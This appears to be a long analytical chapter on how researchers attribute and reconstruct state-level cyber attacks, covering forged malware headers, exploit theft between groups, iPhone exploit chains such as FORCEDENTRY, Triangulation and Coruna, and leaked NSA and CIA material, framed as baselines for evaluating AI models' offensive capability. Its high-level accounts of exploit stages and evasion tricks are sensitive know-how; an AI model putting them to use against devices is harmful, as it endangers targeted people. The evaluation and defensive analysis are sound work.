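The best clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus was its Rich header. Microsoft's tools add this hidden list to a Windows program to record the compilers that produced each part. Olympic Destroyer's list was identical to the one in a Lazarus sample, but Kaspersky found that it didn't match the program. Although the list showed Visual Studio 6, an old set of programming tools, the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010.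 When Kaspersky rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, it got a completely different list. The attackers must have copied the header from Lazarus.

A second sample, uploaded from France a few hours after the attack, supports this because its header was genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

The forgery failed because it contradicted the rest of the file. If the attackers had built the whole program with the old tools, this check would have found nothing wrong. Nobody knows how many better forgeries have succeeded, so analysts can't tell much from the exposed ones about how often planted evidence works.

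Catching the forgery also didn't show who was responsible. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers used a hosting company and a privacy service that the Russian group APT28 had used before, but called attribution an open question. CyberScoop cites a *Washington Post* story in which US intelligence officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had tried to frame North Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* reports that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020.

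### When one group uses another's exploits

Even genuine code overlap can point to the wrong attacker, because groups capture each other's exploits. Kaspersky found that the Equation Group had taken an Internet Explorer exploit from the group behind Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign, and used it against government users in Afghanistan.

Other groups have used the Equation Group's tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the group of that name, also known as APT3, used a variant of the Equation Group's DoublePulsar backdoor against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers' first release in August of that year. Symantec doesn't connect Buckeye with a country, but Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects it with China.

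Buckeye's variant differed from the leaked files in supporting newer versions of Windows. Buckeye installed it with a tool of its own, which combined a flaw that the Equation Group had exploited with another zero-day. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, so it had probably obtained only some of them. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. In *UPSynergy*, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) examined the installation tool more closely and also concluded that Buckeye had developed capabilities of its own.

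In the second known case, researchers could compare the original with the copy. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) examines an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a Windows computer. Microsoft had attributed it to APT31, another Chinese group. Itkin and Cohen, of the Israeli security company Check Point, found that it was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier.

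Two groups can discover the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen needed evidence of copying. Both exploits created a window named "h", used the point (100, 100) and gave a print job the number 5. Both also contained the same pair of Asian characters, which made no sense to speakers of Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Itkin and Cohen rebuilt the exploit and found that they could change all these details without affecting it, so the flaw doesn't explain why the details match.

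The researchers then had to work out who had copied whom. Every Equation Group exploit they examined that needed a window name used "h", as far back as 2008. Jian, the Chinese version, also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code had a purpose in the Equation Group's collection, because EpMe shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. Jian's developers also left a message about an "overflow", which is a different kind of flaw. They seem to have copied code they only partly understood.

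The evidence that Jian existed before the Shadow Brokers released EpMe doesn't depend on build dates, which somebody could have forged. The American defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017, a month before the release. Jian's apparent build date of October 2014 suggests that APT31 had the original more than two years before the leak. Itkin and Cohen think the group had the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, but they don't know how it got them.

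### How certain attribution can be

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, object to treating attribution as a technical problem that is either solvable or not. They describe it as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels. At the tactical level, investigators try to establish how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, they try to establish how the attack was organised and what kind of attacker would do it, and at the strategic level, who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan sum up their view as "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the results depend on the skill and time investigators put in and on what is politically at stake.

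After Olympic Destroyer, Talos argued that investigators should question attribution based only on software. It added that organisations with intercepted messages or human sources may be the least willing to share what they know, because doing so would reveal how they got it. Talos's argument is a serious problem for private researchers, who often have little except the software, but a weaker objection to Rid and Buchanan, who also want investigators to use other evidence. The Equation Group case is somewhere in between, because Kaspersky had evidence from servers and victims, and more than a decade of samples, as well as code.

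Governments need to know who was behind an attack because they may want to accuse somebody or retaliate. Edwards (2017) uses a game-theoretic model to examine when a victim should tolerate an attack and how a mischievous third party can undermine peace between two others. A planted clue is dangerous in that setting even if it fools people for only a few days.

### Skill without a name

People who test AI systems have less need to know who the attacker was. For comparison, they need the attacker's tier, meaning its rough level of skill and resources. Even if they learned that the Equation Group was the NSA, they wouldn't know how many people worked on GrayFish or how long the work took. They can judge the tier partly from how a group works. Kaspersky observed that criminals typically send the same malicious file to every victim, whereas states build platforms that they adapt to each victim.

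An attacker can disguise its tier as well as its identity. One part of Fanny installed itself as clumsily as ordinary criminal malware does. Kaspersky thinks Fanny's makers wanted automated systems to mistake it for a common bot, so that nobody would study it. This seems to have worked. By 2010 researchers knew that what looked like criminal malware had used Stuxnet's shortcut exploit before Stuxnet did, but few paid much attention.

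Testers also need to know which samples belong together and whether the group that used a tool wrote it. If they credited APT31 with discovering the flaw that Jian exploits, they would overrate the group's ability to find flaws and overlook its ability to rebuild another group's exploit from compiled code. They should compare a model that finds an unknown Windows flaw with the Equation Group's work on EpMe, and a model that builds its own version of a captured exploit with APT31's work on Jian.

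## Recovering modern phone attacks from the traces they leave

The Windows tools described above date mostly from 2005 to 2014, so a tester who relied on them would compare a 2026 model with hackers from more than a decade ago. Much of the recent public evidence about top-tier attacks comes from phones, especially iPhones. Outsiders have less to work with on a phone than on a PC, but they have recovered large parts of three advanced attacks: FORCEDENTRY, Operation Triangulation and Coruna.

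### What an iPhone hides and what it keeps

Apple decides what software an iPhone may run and prevents each app from reading other apps' files or memory. These restrictions protect users from malicious apps, but they also prevent any antivirus app from scanning the whole phone and sending suspicious files to the antivirus company. In iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*, Boris Larin of Kaspersky said that "the closed nature of the iOS ecosystem" had made investigating Triangulation slow and difficult.

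*Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* (Paganini, 2023) describes an implant that existed only in the phone's memory, not its storage, so restarting the phone removed it. The implant also deleted itself after 30 days unless its operators extended that period.

Victims also notice less than they used to. In 2016, customers of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, were still sending targets malicious links by text message, and a suspicious target could pass the link to researchers. Newer attacks are often zero-click, meaning they work without any action by the victim. *Exploit archaeology* (O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, 2022) reports that attackers had used zero-click exploits against activists and other civil society targets for more than half a decade "with little public analysis".

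But a phone keeps records in normal use, and attackers don't always erase them. A backup to a computer contains message attachments and databases, including one that lists which programs used the network. Crash logs show which program failed and when. An implant also has to send the data it steals somewhere, so anyone who controls the local Wi-Fi can see the connections, though usually not their contents. With luck, researchers can also capture the malicious message.

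### FORCEDENTRY: an exploit in an old backup

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined a Saudi activist's phone, found it infected with NSO's Pegasus spyware, and kept a backup. Citizen Lab's *FORCEDENTRY NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild* (2021) describes how the researchers found the exploit only later, when they re-examined the backup. They found 31 files that had reached the phone just before the infection, all with names ending in ".gif", though none was a GIF image. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny file that crashed part of the phone's messaging software, and the other four were PDFs. Citizen Lab had seen matching crashes on another hacked phone, so it suspected an exploit and sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Apple confirmed a zero-day and released a fix six days later.

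Citizen Lab attributed the attack to NSO with high confidence, partly because of a bug that it had seen only in Pegasus. When the spyware removed its name from the phone's data-usage records, it left related entries behind. The spyware also used a process name that had appeared in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020. Citizen Lab's earlier report did not include that name, so a forger could not have copied it from there.

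The researchers shared the exploit with Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days. Beer and Groß (2021) found that the exploit attacked software that reads an old format for scanned documents. The format has no scripting, so NSO's developers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small virtual computer inside the image reader, then ran the next step of the attack on it.

Groß noticed that opening the file left unexpected data in memory, and one piece of it was the attack's next step. Beer and Groß (2022) describe how this step misused legitimate features of Apple's software to escape the restricted process that handles images. Because it corrupted no memory at this stage, the newest defences against memory corruption would not have stopped it. It also tried to delete the file that had delivered it, but copies survived in the backup.

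The exploit then reported the phone's model and system version to the attackers' server and fetched another program, which the researchers did not have. The researchers could therefore learn from the file how NSO got into the phone, but not how it took over the rest of the system. Project Zero also had no samples of NSO's zero-click attacks on Android phones.

Beer and Groß, who study such exploits for a living, called FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. They judged that NSO's capabilities rivalled "those previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states". They were comparing NSO's work with what outsiders believed about the best states, because they had no secret state exploit to compare it with.

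### Operation Triangulation: the attack on Kaspersky's phones

After Kaspersky's analysts noticed the attack on the office Wi-Fi, they used backups of their colleagues' phones to build a timeline of events on each one. They found a suspicious process in the records and wrote a tool that checks any backup for it. They then saw that folders for message attachments had changed seconds before the process ran, but were empty. The most likely explanation was that an attachment had arrived and the attackers had deleted it, so the team set out to intercept one.

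By December 2023 Kaspersky had almost finished analysing the whole exploit chain, the series of exploits that together take full control of a device. It used four zero-days and worked on iPhones with versions of iOS up to 16.2. The attack had four main stages:

1. The phone received an iMessage with a malicious attachment and processed it without showing anything to the user. A flaw in code from the early 1990s for handling fonts let the attackers run their own program.
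2. Some 11,000 lines of JavaScript, scrambled to make them unreadable, gave the attackers access to all the phone's memory and got past a hardware protection.
3. The attackers erased their traces and opened an invisible web page, which checked whether the phone belonged to the intended victim.
4. If it did, they broke in a second time, through the browser, and loaded the spyware.

Kaspersky called this attack chain the most sophisticated it had ever seen. The fourth stage looks redundant, because the attackers already had full control after the second. It attacked the kernel, the core of the operating system, through the same two flaws as before, but with almost entirely different code. The code contained many tools that the attack hardly used. The attackers seem to have assembled the chain from a larger stock of exploits rather than written it all for this operation.

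### A hardware feature nobody had documented

Recent iPhones have a hardware protection that should stop an attacker from changing the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory, even if the attacker can change the rest. The Triangulation attackers got around it with a feature of Apple's chips that Apple's own software doesn't use. Larin found no mention of the feature in the firmware, in the files that describe the hardware or in the source code Apple has published. He worked out that it belongs to the graphics processor, and tests on real hardware supported this. But he couldn't explain how the attackers had learned that the feature existed or how to use it.

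Larin first thought the feature required a secret checksum as a kind of password. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the checksum as an error-correcting code, which memory uses to detect and repair damaged data. Kaspersky concluded from this that the feature gives direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory, and that Apple probably meant it for testing.

Martin's discovery makes it more plausible that the attackers found the feature by experiment. They would still have had to guess that it existed, find all its controls and work out the order in which to use them. Or Apple may have revealed the details by mistake in a software release, or somebody may have stolen them or passed them on. In June 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, accused Apple of helping the NSA, which Apple denied. The hardware evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these explanations,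 and Kaspersky said the question "still remains a mystery".

This gap would matter a lot in an AI benchmark, because the recovered code would look the same whether the attackers found the feature by experiment or read about it in a stolen manual. If they found it by experiment, that took extraordinary hardware reverse engineering, and a model that repeated it would have matched them. If they used a manual, the difficult part was getting it, and the exploit itself may have taken only ordinary work.

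### Coruna: one kit and three users

In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete chains. The kit covers iOS 13 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The victim only has to open a malicious web page, which identifies the phone's model and software and sends the matching exploits. Google recovered the kit in pieces during 2025, as three different groups used it.

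| When | Who used it | Targets | What Google recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A few chosen people | Parts of one chain |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites | Several browser exploits, before the server went offline |
| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited its fake finance websites | All five chains and the payload |

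The kit's careful users revealed little of it because they sent exploits only to selected phones. Google got the whole kit when criminals began using it on phones indiscriminately. On one site, the criminals mistakenly installed the debug version, which developers use for testing. That version helped the analysts a great deal because it still contained the developers' names for the exploits and the kit itself.

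Some of the criminals' links still worked when Google published, so Kaspersky was able to get its own full copy of the exploit kit and analyze it in *Coruna*. Google had noticed that two of the exploits used the same flaws as Triangulation. This alone proved little, because the flaws had been public for years and other researchers had written exploits for them. Kaspersky compared the code and found that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one in Triangulation. The other four used the same framework, and their developers had written two of them after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in 2023.

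The updated exploit in Coruna suggests that its developers had the original source code. It checks for iOS 17.2 and for chips that Apple released in autumn 2023, although Apple had fixed the flaws in iOS 16.5, before either existed. The checks are useless there but make sense in the newer exploits. Kaspersky infers that the developers added them to shared source code and then recompiled everything. Somebody who had only captured a copy, as APT31 did with the Equation Group's exploit, would have had no reason to add them to the older exploit. Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in Coruna and in the earlier attack.

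Even the full kit lacked the original spyware. The payload that Google recovered steals cryptocurrency and bank details and writes its log messages in Chinese, so the criminals had probably replaced the first customer's spyware with it. Kaspersky also found that the code supports exploits for older, 32-bit devices, but those exploit files were missing.

### Who built Coruna, and how it spread

Google did not name the developer, but noted that the comments in the code were in native English. iVerify, an American phone-security company that analysed the kit separately, saw similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. iVerify's Rocky Cole told *WIRED* that these were "very likely US government tools", as quoted in Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), but the company's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says without qualification,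 "Built by the United States".

The most specific evidence of who built Coruna comes from two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor. In a TechCrunch report reproduced in BHRRC's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools*, they said that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. Schneier summarises this as showing that Coruna is "definitely of US origin", which is a stronger claim than the former employees made.

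Their account matches the technical evidence, so Trenchant probably built at least some of the kit. It is less clear which government used it first. A contractor can have several customers, and Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* quotes the report as saying only that the tools were meant for "Western spies". The shared code doesn't show who ran Triangulation either, because Kaspersky identified only a common author.

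Nobody has established how the kit reached Russian spies and Chinese criminals. Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, was sentenced to seven years in prison for selling eight hacking tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million. daily.dev's *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* says Coruna appears to have leaked this way. That would explain how the Russian spies got it, but the published accounts don't show that Coruna was one of the eight tools, and Pixel Envy calls the leak unexplained. Google suggests there is an active market in second-hand exploits, which fits what happened, but it doesn't identify any of the sellers.

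### How recent the evidence is

These cases make the public record much more current. Citizen Lab exposed FORCEDENTRY about seven months after its first known use. The newest parts of Coruna seem to date from around December 2023, a little over two years before Google's report. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) reported in September on infections from the previous December and January.

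But it takes much less evidence to confirm an infection than to explain an exploit. Citizen Lab knew that NSO had used another zero-click attack, KISMET, in 2020, but in 2021 it was not aware of anyone having publicly identified the flaw. Even when researchers have the files, analysis can take a long time. Apple fixed the flaws behind BLASTPASS, a later NSO exploit, in September 2023, and *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) gave a detailed account 18 months later. A tester who wants a complete, well-understood chain in December 2026 therefore has to use one from about 2023. Attackers and Apple's defences may both have improved a lot since then.

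Criminals have made such kits easier to find. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that used kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families between May and November 2026. The operation targeted people in over 47 countries. The attacks work on iPhones missing the necessary updates, so they give researchers more copies of known techniques but little evidence about the best current ones.

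### Whose skill a purchased exploit shows

Beer and Groß describe NSO as selling hacking to states that can't do it themselves. When such a state uses Pegasus, the exploit is evidence of NSO's skill and the state's budget. The state still chooses the targets, and Citizen Lab argues that customers' reckless choices keep exposing NSO. A clumsy operation may therefore use a sophisticated exploit that its operators could not have written.

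Capable states also use tools that are much weaker than their best. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*, reports that the French company Sekoia attributed a phone-hacking campaign to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Sekoia calls the exploits "n-days", meaning they used publicly known flaws. If enough targets have old software, there is no reason to risk exposing a zero-day, so this campaign is poor evidence of the best APT29 can do.

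A defender who wants to know what a government could do to a phone has little reason to care whether the government bought the exploit or wrote it. The best-resourced states also rely on contractors. If the former L3Harris employees are right, Coruna is a sample of what one of those states, or a close ally, could order, and is therefore a better guide to those states' capabilities than Pegasus, which many governments can buy. It still doesn't show what agencies develop themselves and don't share with contractors.

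If a model writes an exploit chain like Coruna's, testers should compare it with the kit's developers, who maintained a common framework across several generations of iPhones, not with the Russian and Chinese groups that only obtained and ran the kit.

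## Checking outside findings against leaked secrets

Private researchers rarely find out whether they were right, because the governments that build malware don't discuss it. But a lot of secret material became public between 2013 and 2017. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of the agency's documents, the Shadow Brokers released some of its hacking tools, and WikiLeaks published internal CIA pages under the name Vault 7. Officials have also talked to journalists about Stuxnet.

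Leak tests compare outside researchers' findings with leaked secrets. A finding is a hit if the secrets confirm it and a miss if they contradict it. An omission is something important in the secrets that the researchers had not reported. The test is fair only if the researchers published before the leak, and in some cases they could already have read part of it.

### The cipher in the Shadow Brokers' files

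The Shadow Brokers appeared on 13 August 2016 with two encrypted archives that they said came from the Equation Group. They gave away the password to one and asked for a million bitcoins for the other. They offered no technical proof, but Kaspersky had published findings on the group 18 months earlier and could compare the leaked files with them.

Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware* describes nearly 300 megabytes of exploits, tools and scripts in the free archive, the newest from October 2013. Kaspersky's earlier samples had contained 20 compiled versions of the Equation group's encryption code, which unusually subtracts the number 61C88647. The archive had 347 instances of such code in more than 300 files, and Kaspersky concluded with high confidence that the tools were related to the group's malware.

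The number might still have come from the compiler. In a comment below the article, Evgeny Yakovlev linked to the rule that makes GCC, a widely used compiler, turn some additions into subtractions. Better evidence came a few days after the leak, when the news site The Intercept published an NSA manual from Snowden's collection. According to the manual, operators had to use a particular 16-character string with a program called SECONDDATE, and the same string appears in the Shadow Brokers' files for that program. *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a report that some tool names also match Snowden's documents, but a forger could have copied any names that were already public. The string was still secret when the Shadow Brokers released the files, so the files almost certainly came from the NSA. Kaspersky had grouped the tools correctly, and its clues had pointed to the right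 country.

The archive also showed how much outsiders had missed. Kaspersky's 2015 findings were mostly about Windows malware, but the leaked exploits attacked routers and firewalls. Antiy's *From Equation to Equations* says these exploits showed that the group could install lasting implants on firewalls from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and other makers. Firewalls don't normally run antivirus software, so antivirus telemetry would not have revealed these implants. Cisco confirmed that one exploit used a flaw it had not known about, so the NSA had probably kept a working zero-day for about three years.

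The Shadow Brokers' fifth release, in April 2017, contained Windows exploits, including EternalBlue, which other attackers soon used in the destructive worms WannaCry and NotPetya. It also contained notes by operators recording what they did on particular days, whereas an implant usually shows only what its operators were able to do. Check Point Research's *Nazar* (2020) quotes a note from July 2012 celebrating that a target's computer had called back, and another from November 2012 that says "checking logs - we are clean".

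### What CIA staff thought of the Equation report

In February 2015, soon after Kaspersky's report, CIA developers used an internal page to discuss what the Equation Group had done wrong and how to avoid the same mistakes. WikiLeaks published the page in March 2017 as part of Vault 7. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of leaking the Vault 7 material, so there is little doubt that it is genuine.

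The discussion confirms most of Kaspersky's method. The CIA staff thought shared code had helped the company most in connecting the tools, followed by the way the group had acquired and used its domain names. They attributed the odd subtraction to a single encryption library that stored the constants in negative form. The NSA's cryptographers had approved that library and told everybody to use it after developers made mistakes with encryption. If this is right, Kaspersky was correct to treat the number as a mark of common origin, although the evidence it had could not on its own rule out an accident of the compiler.

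The CIA staff also identified a mistake. One of them wrote that "Equation Group" was a collection of tools rather than a specific group, with most of the tools coming from the NSA's hacking unit and some from the CIA's own Information Operations Center. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* had described a single actor and said the company named it for "their love for encryption algorithms". The CIA's explanation was that the developers were following a rule. Guerrero-Saade (2019) warns of this kind of error, in which analysts see a pattern and attribute motives to an institution that may never have had them.

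The CIA staff were describing another agency's work, partly from hearsay, so they may have some details wrong. But they were well placed to know whether some of the tools were their own. A tester who attributes everything labeled Equation to one team will overestimate the range of what that team could do.

### The catalogue entry for hard drives

In December 2013 *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of NSA hacking equipment. An entry dated June 2008 describes IRATEMONK, a tool that replaces a hard drive's firmware so that the attackers' software can run whenever the computer starts. The entry lists drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, and marks the tool as ready for use.

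The hard-drive module Kaspersky found does much the same thing, so it counts as a match in function. This wasn't a blind test, because the catalogue had been public for 14 months when Kaspersky reported the module. But the company still had to find the module on victims' machines and work out the disk commands, and the catalogue couldn't have helped much with either.

Each source has details that the other lacks. According to the catalogue, operators could install IRATEMONK over a network or by interdiction (intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer). The catalogue also shows that the technique existed about two years before Kaspersky's oldest copy of the module. Kaspersky had versions from 2010 and 2013, so it could show how the tool developed after the catalogue entry was written. The catalogue lists a unit cost of zero dollars, presumably because copying software is free, but not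 the development cost.

### Regin and the QWERTY keylogger

Regin is a fairer test. Symantec and Kaspersky described it in November 2014 as a modular spying platform that a state had probably built, but neither named the state. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published the code of QWERTY, a keylogger from Snowden's collection. Ten days later, Costin Raiu and Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky compared it with Regin and found that one part of QWERTY matched a Regin plugin and that QWERTY needed another Regin module to work. They concluded that the same developers had made both, or that two teams had worked together.

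QWERTY was a plugin for WARRIORPRIDE, a hacking platform shared by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The outsiders were therefore right that a state had made Regin and that its parts belonged to one platform, though they had not reported that several countries used it. The Intercept had already linked Regin to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and to GCHQ's hack of the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom, but it also drew on Snowden's documents.

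The leak complicates Kaspersky's separate judgment that different groups made Regin and the Equation Group's tools. The developers may well have been different, but the agencies behind them were close allies, and comparing the code revealed little sign of that alliance.

### Babar, as seen by an agency and by private analysts

Babar allows a different comparison because an intelligence agency and private researchers both analysed the same malware family. In slides from 2011, Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSEC, described an espionage operation it called SNOWGLOBE. *Le Monde* reported on the slides in March 2014, and *Der Spiegel* published them in January 2015.

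CSEC had noticed the malware in November 2009 through its own WARRIORPRIDE implants, which were on some of the same computers. It concluded with "moderate certainty" that a French intelligence agency was responsible. Some of the evidence was the kind private analysts use. The developers called the program Babar, after the elephant in French children's books. One of them had the user name "titi", and they abbreviated "kilobyte" in the French way. CSEC could also see the victims, who included Iranian nuclear and research organisations, and the servers that collected their data.

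In February 2015 Marion Marschalek of the security company Cyphort and researchers at the German company G Data published analyses of samples that fitted the slides. They explained in much more detail how Babar worked, including how it recorded conversations in internet phone programs. They thought the samples were probably the malware in the slides but said the code could not prove who had made it. *Big Game Hunting* (Marquis-Boire, Marschalek and Guarnieri, 2015) notes that attention had until then focused on China, Russia and Iran.

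Bernard Barbier, a former technical director of the French foreign intelligence service, confirmed in a 2016 talk to students that the Canadians had been right to conclude that the developer was French. CSEC did better at identifying the author because it knew more about the victims. The private analysts gave the public a better account of what the program did, although nobody outside CSEC knows what its unpublished technical reports contained. The analysts also had help from the slides, so Babar is weak evidence of whether they could have identified France by themselves.

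### The NSA's list of other hackers

These cases test claims about tools that outsiders had already found. We need someone else's list to estimate how many tools outsiders had missed, and the Shadow Brokers' fifth release contained one.

When the NSA breaks into a computer, other spies may already be there. They could steal the NSA's tools or, if careless, draw attention to the machine. An NSA team called Territorial Dispute wrote scripts to look for them. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reports that the NSA set up the team after hackers believed to be Chinese stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter in 2007. The team at first wanted to catch such thefts in progress, and only later began to warn the NSA's own operators about other spies.

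The scripts contain 45 signatures, labelled SIG1 to SIG45, with no names of groups or countries. Each looks for a few file names, Windows registry entries or similar traces. When one matches, the operator may see an instruction such as "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK" or a warning that the tool is friendly. Former officials told The Intercept that the people who ran the scripts didn't know what they were looking for.

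The CrySyS Lab and the Hungarian company Ukatemi, led by Boldizsár Bencsáth, spent a year trying to identify the 45. They searched the web for each trace and compared it with the lab's collection of about 150 terabytes of malware, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices*. They found thousands of samples. Because the NSA had numbered the signatures as it added them, the lab also used their order to estimate when each one was added.

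Most signatures had only one to five traces, while security companies often collect dozens or hundreds for one group. The researchers suspected that the NSA wanted to tell its operators as little as possible. But an intelligence official told The Intercept that the NSA used so few because two or three good traces are enough.

Bencsáth's team matched SIG8 to Stuxnet, SIG16 to Flame and SIG1 to Agent.btz, a worm that had entered classified US military networks. A former official said the NSA added the Stuxnet signature in 2010, after the worm had begun to spread out of control, as part of "cleanup efforts". SIG25 appears to be Dark Hotel, a group that may be South Korean. The NSA was probably tracking some of its tools in 2011, about three years before outsiders described the group. SIG32 matched malware that Trend Micro had listed in 2010, but nobody had connected it with a state.

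### Entries that outsiders identified later

The signatures are easy to misread. SIG37, for example, consists of a single file name, godown.dll. CrySyS Lab found the name in a file on VirusTotal that an automated comment had labelled as Iron Tiger, a group believed to be Chinese. Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020), by Guerrero-Saade, showed that the label had nothing to do with godown.dll. The file was a copy of an antivirus installer's memory, full of unrelated malware signatures. Sophos' *Shadow Broker leaked NSA files point to unknown APT group* also calls the label a red herring.

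Guerrero-Saade then searched for the file name and found a spying tool that no security company had publicly described. He called it Nazar. It contained traces of Persian, and the known victims were all in Iran, so he suggested with low confidence that it might be a domestic surveillance tool. It was probably most active between 2010 and 2013.

An entry that outsiders don't recognise may be a simple tool. Check Point Research found that Nazar consisted mostly of free software for recording sound, keystrokes and screenshots. Godown.dll only shuts down the computer. The memory dump turned out to be useful after all, because it contained antivirus signatures from 2015 that included the names of other Nazar files. At least one company could therefore detect Nazar two years before the leak but hadn't told the public.

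Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* identifies SIG27 as a framework that spied on about 20 known victims, in countries including Syria, Iran and Russia. Its operators compiled a new copy for each victim just before sending it. Kaspersky found the framework in 2018, after at least eight years of use. The last activity Kaspersky knew of was in 2017, and the operators may have stopped because of the leak.

The fast16 driver, which researchers identified in 2026, is on the separate driver list in the same release, not among the 45. That list also names ordinary security products. SentinelLABS describes the fast16 entry as unlike any of the others.

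If the Shadow Brokers' copy dates from 2013, as most researchers believe, the NSA knew about DarkUniverse at least five years before Kaspersky found it, about Nazar at least seven years before Guerrero-Saade did, and about fast16 at least 13 years before SentinelLABS did. Outsiders had the leaked list to work from in all three cases, so the gaps might have been longer without it.

### A rough coverage rate

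The list can be used to estimate how much of the NSA's knowledge outsiders shared. SecurityWeek names ten groups or tools that CrySyS Lab matched. The total is still ten after removing Iron Tiger, because of the mistake over SIG37, and adding Agent.btz. Six of these were public by the end of 2013: Agent.btz, Stuxnet, Duqu, Flame, TeamSpy and the Elderwood group. Turla, APT28, Dark Hotel and Animal Farm (Babar's makers) became public in 2014 and 2015. The table assumes that each name belongs to exactly one signature.

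| Date | Signatures with a named public match | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013, when the NSA probably lost the list | 6 | 13% |
| March 2018, when CrySyS Lab published | 10 | 22% |
| May 2020, with DarkUniverse and Nazar | 12 | 27% |

These rates are minimums. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, also links the CrySyS report to a family called FlowerShop, which would bring the last figure to 13, or 29%. More importantly, The Intercept says the lab had definitively identified only "a handful" of groups but had plausible guesses for many others. If half of the remaining 33 signatures also belong to known groups, coverage in 2020 was about 63%. A fair estimate of coverage is therefore between a quarter and two thirds.

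Several biases make even this range too generous. The list contains only what the NSA had noticed, so it omits any operation good enough to escape both the NSA and private researchers. Some entries may be on the list because outsiders had published them first. The list also leaves out most of the NSA's own arsenal, which matters most for measuring elite state capability.

Other biases make the rate too low. All 45 entries count equally, so missing a crude tool like Nazar lowers the rate as much as missing Stuxnet would. Antivirus companies may recognise files that they have never written about. Some entries may describe different tools from the same group, and outsiders might know the group but not that tool. The list is also from 2013, when far fewer people did this work. The rate for 2026 could be much higher or, if attackers have learned from these leaks, lower.

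### Stuxnet according to officials

No government has published documents that explain Stuxnet, so the nearest substitute is what officials have told journalists, mostly anonymously. David Sanger described the operation in *The New York Times* and in his book *Confront and Conceal* in June 2012. According to Sanger, the operation was code-named Olympic Games and began in 2006 under President George W. Bush, and the United States and Israel ran it together. They first sent in a program to map the computers at the Natanz plant. They then tested the attack on centrifuges that Libya had given up, which were the same type as those at Natanz. People with access to the plant helped get the malware in, some of them unknowingly.

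Symantec's 2010 scenario involved stolen design documents, a replica of the plant's control hardware, and a contractor or insider. It holds up well against Sanger's account. Sanger's sources also said that the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves. Langner made the same argument in 2013, but Sanger had already published by then, so it doesn't count as an independent finding. Washington also wanted to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran, which no analysis of the code could have revealed.

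The forensic evidence on how Stuxnet spread is better than the officials' account. Sanger's sources said that an error in a new version let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop, and some of them blamed the Israelis. The infection records inside Stuxnet instead lead back to five organisations, which Kaspersky in 2014 identified as Iranian companies, most of them industrial suppliers. The exploits that spread the worm also look deliberate. The officials may have misunderstood a technical briefing, or preferred a story in which somebody else was at fault. Because leaks can be wrong, a finding that contradicts one is not necessarily the analysts' mistake.

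Seven years after Sanger, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News (2019) that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an insider for the operation. The CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch for help in 2004. The insider, whom they described as an Iranian engineer, used a front company to get into Natanz several times in 2007. He collected details the developers needed to adapt the code, and then helped get it inside, probably with a USB stick.

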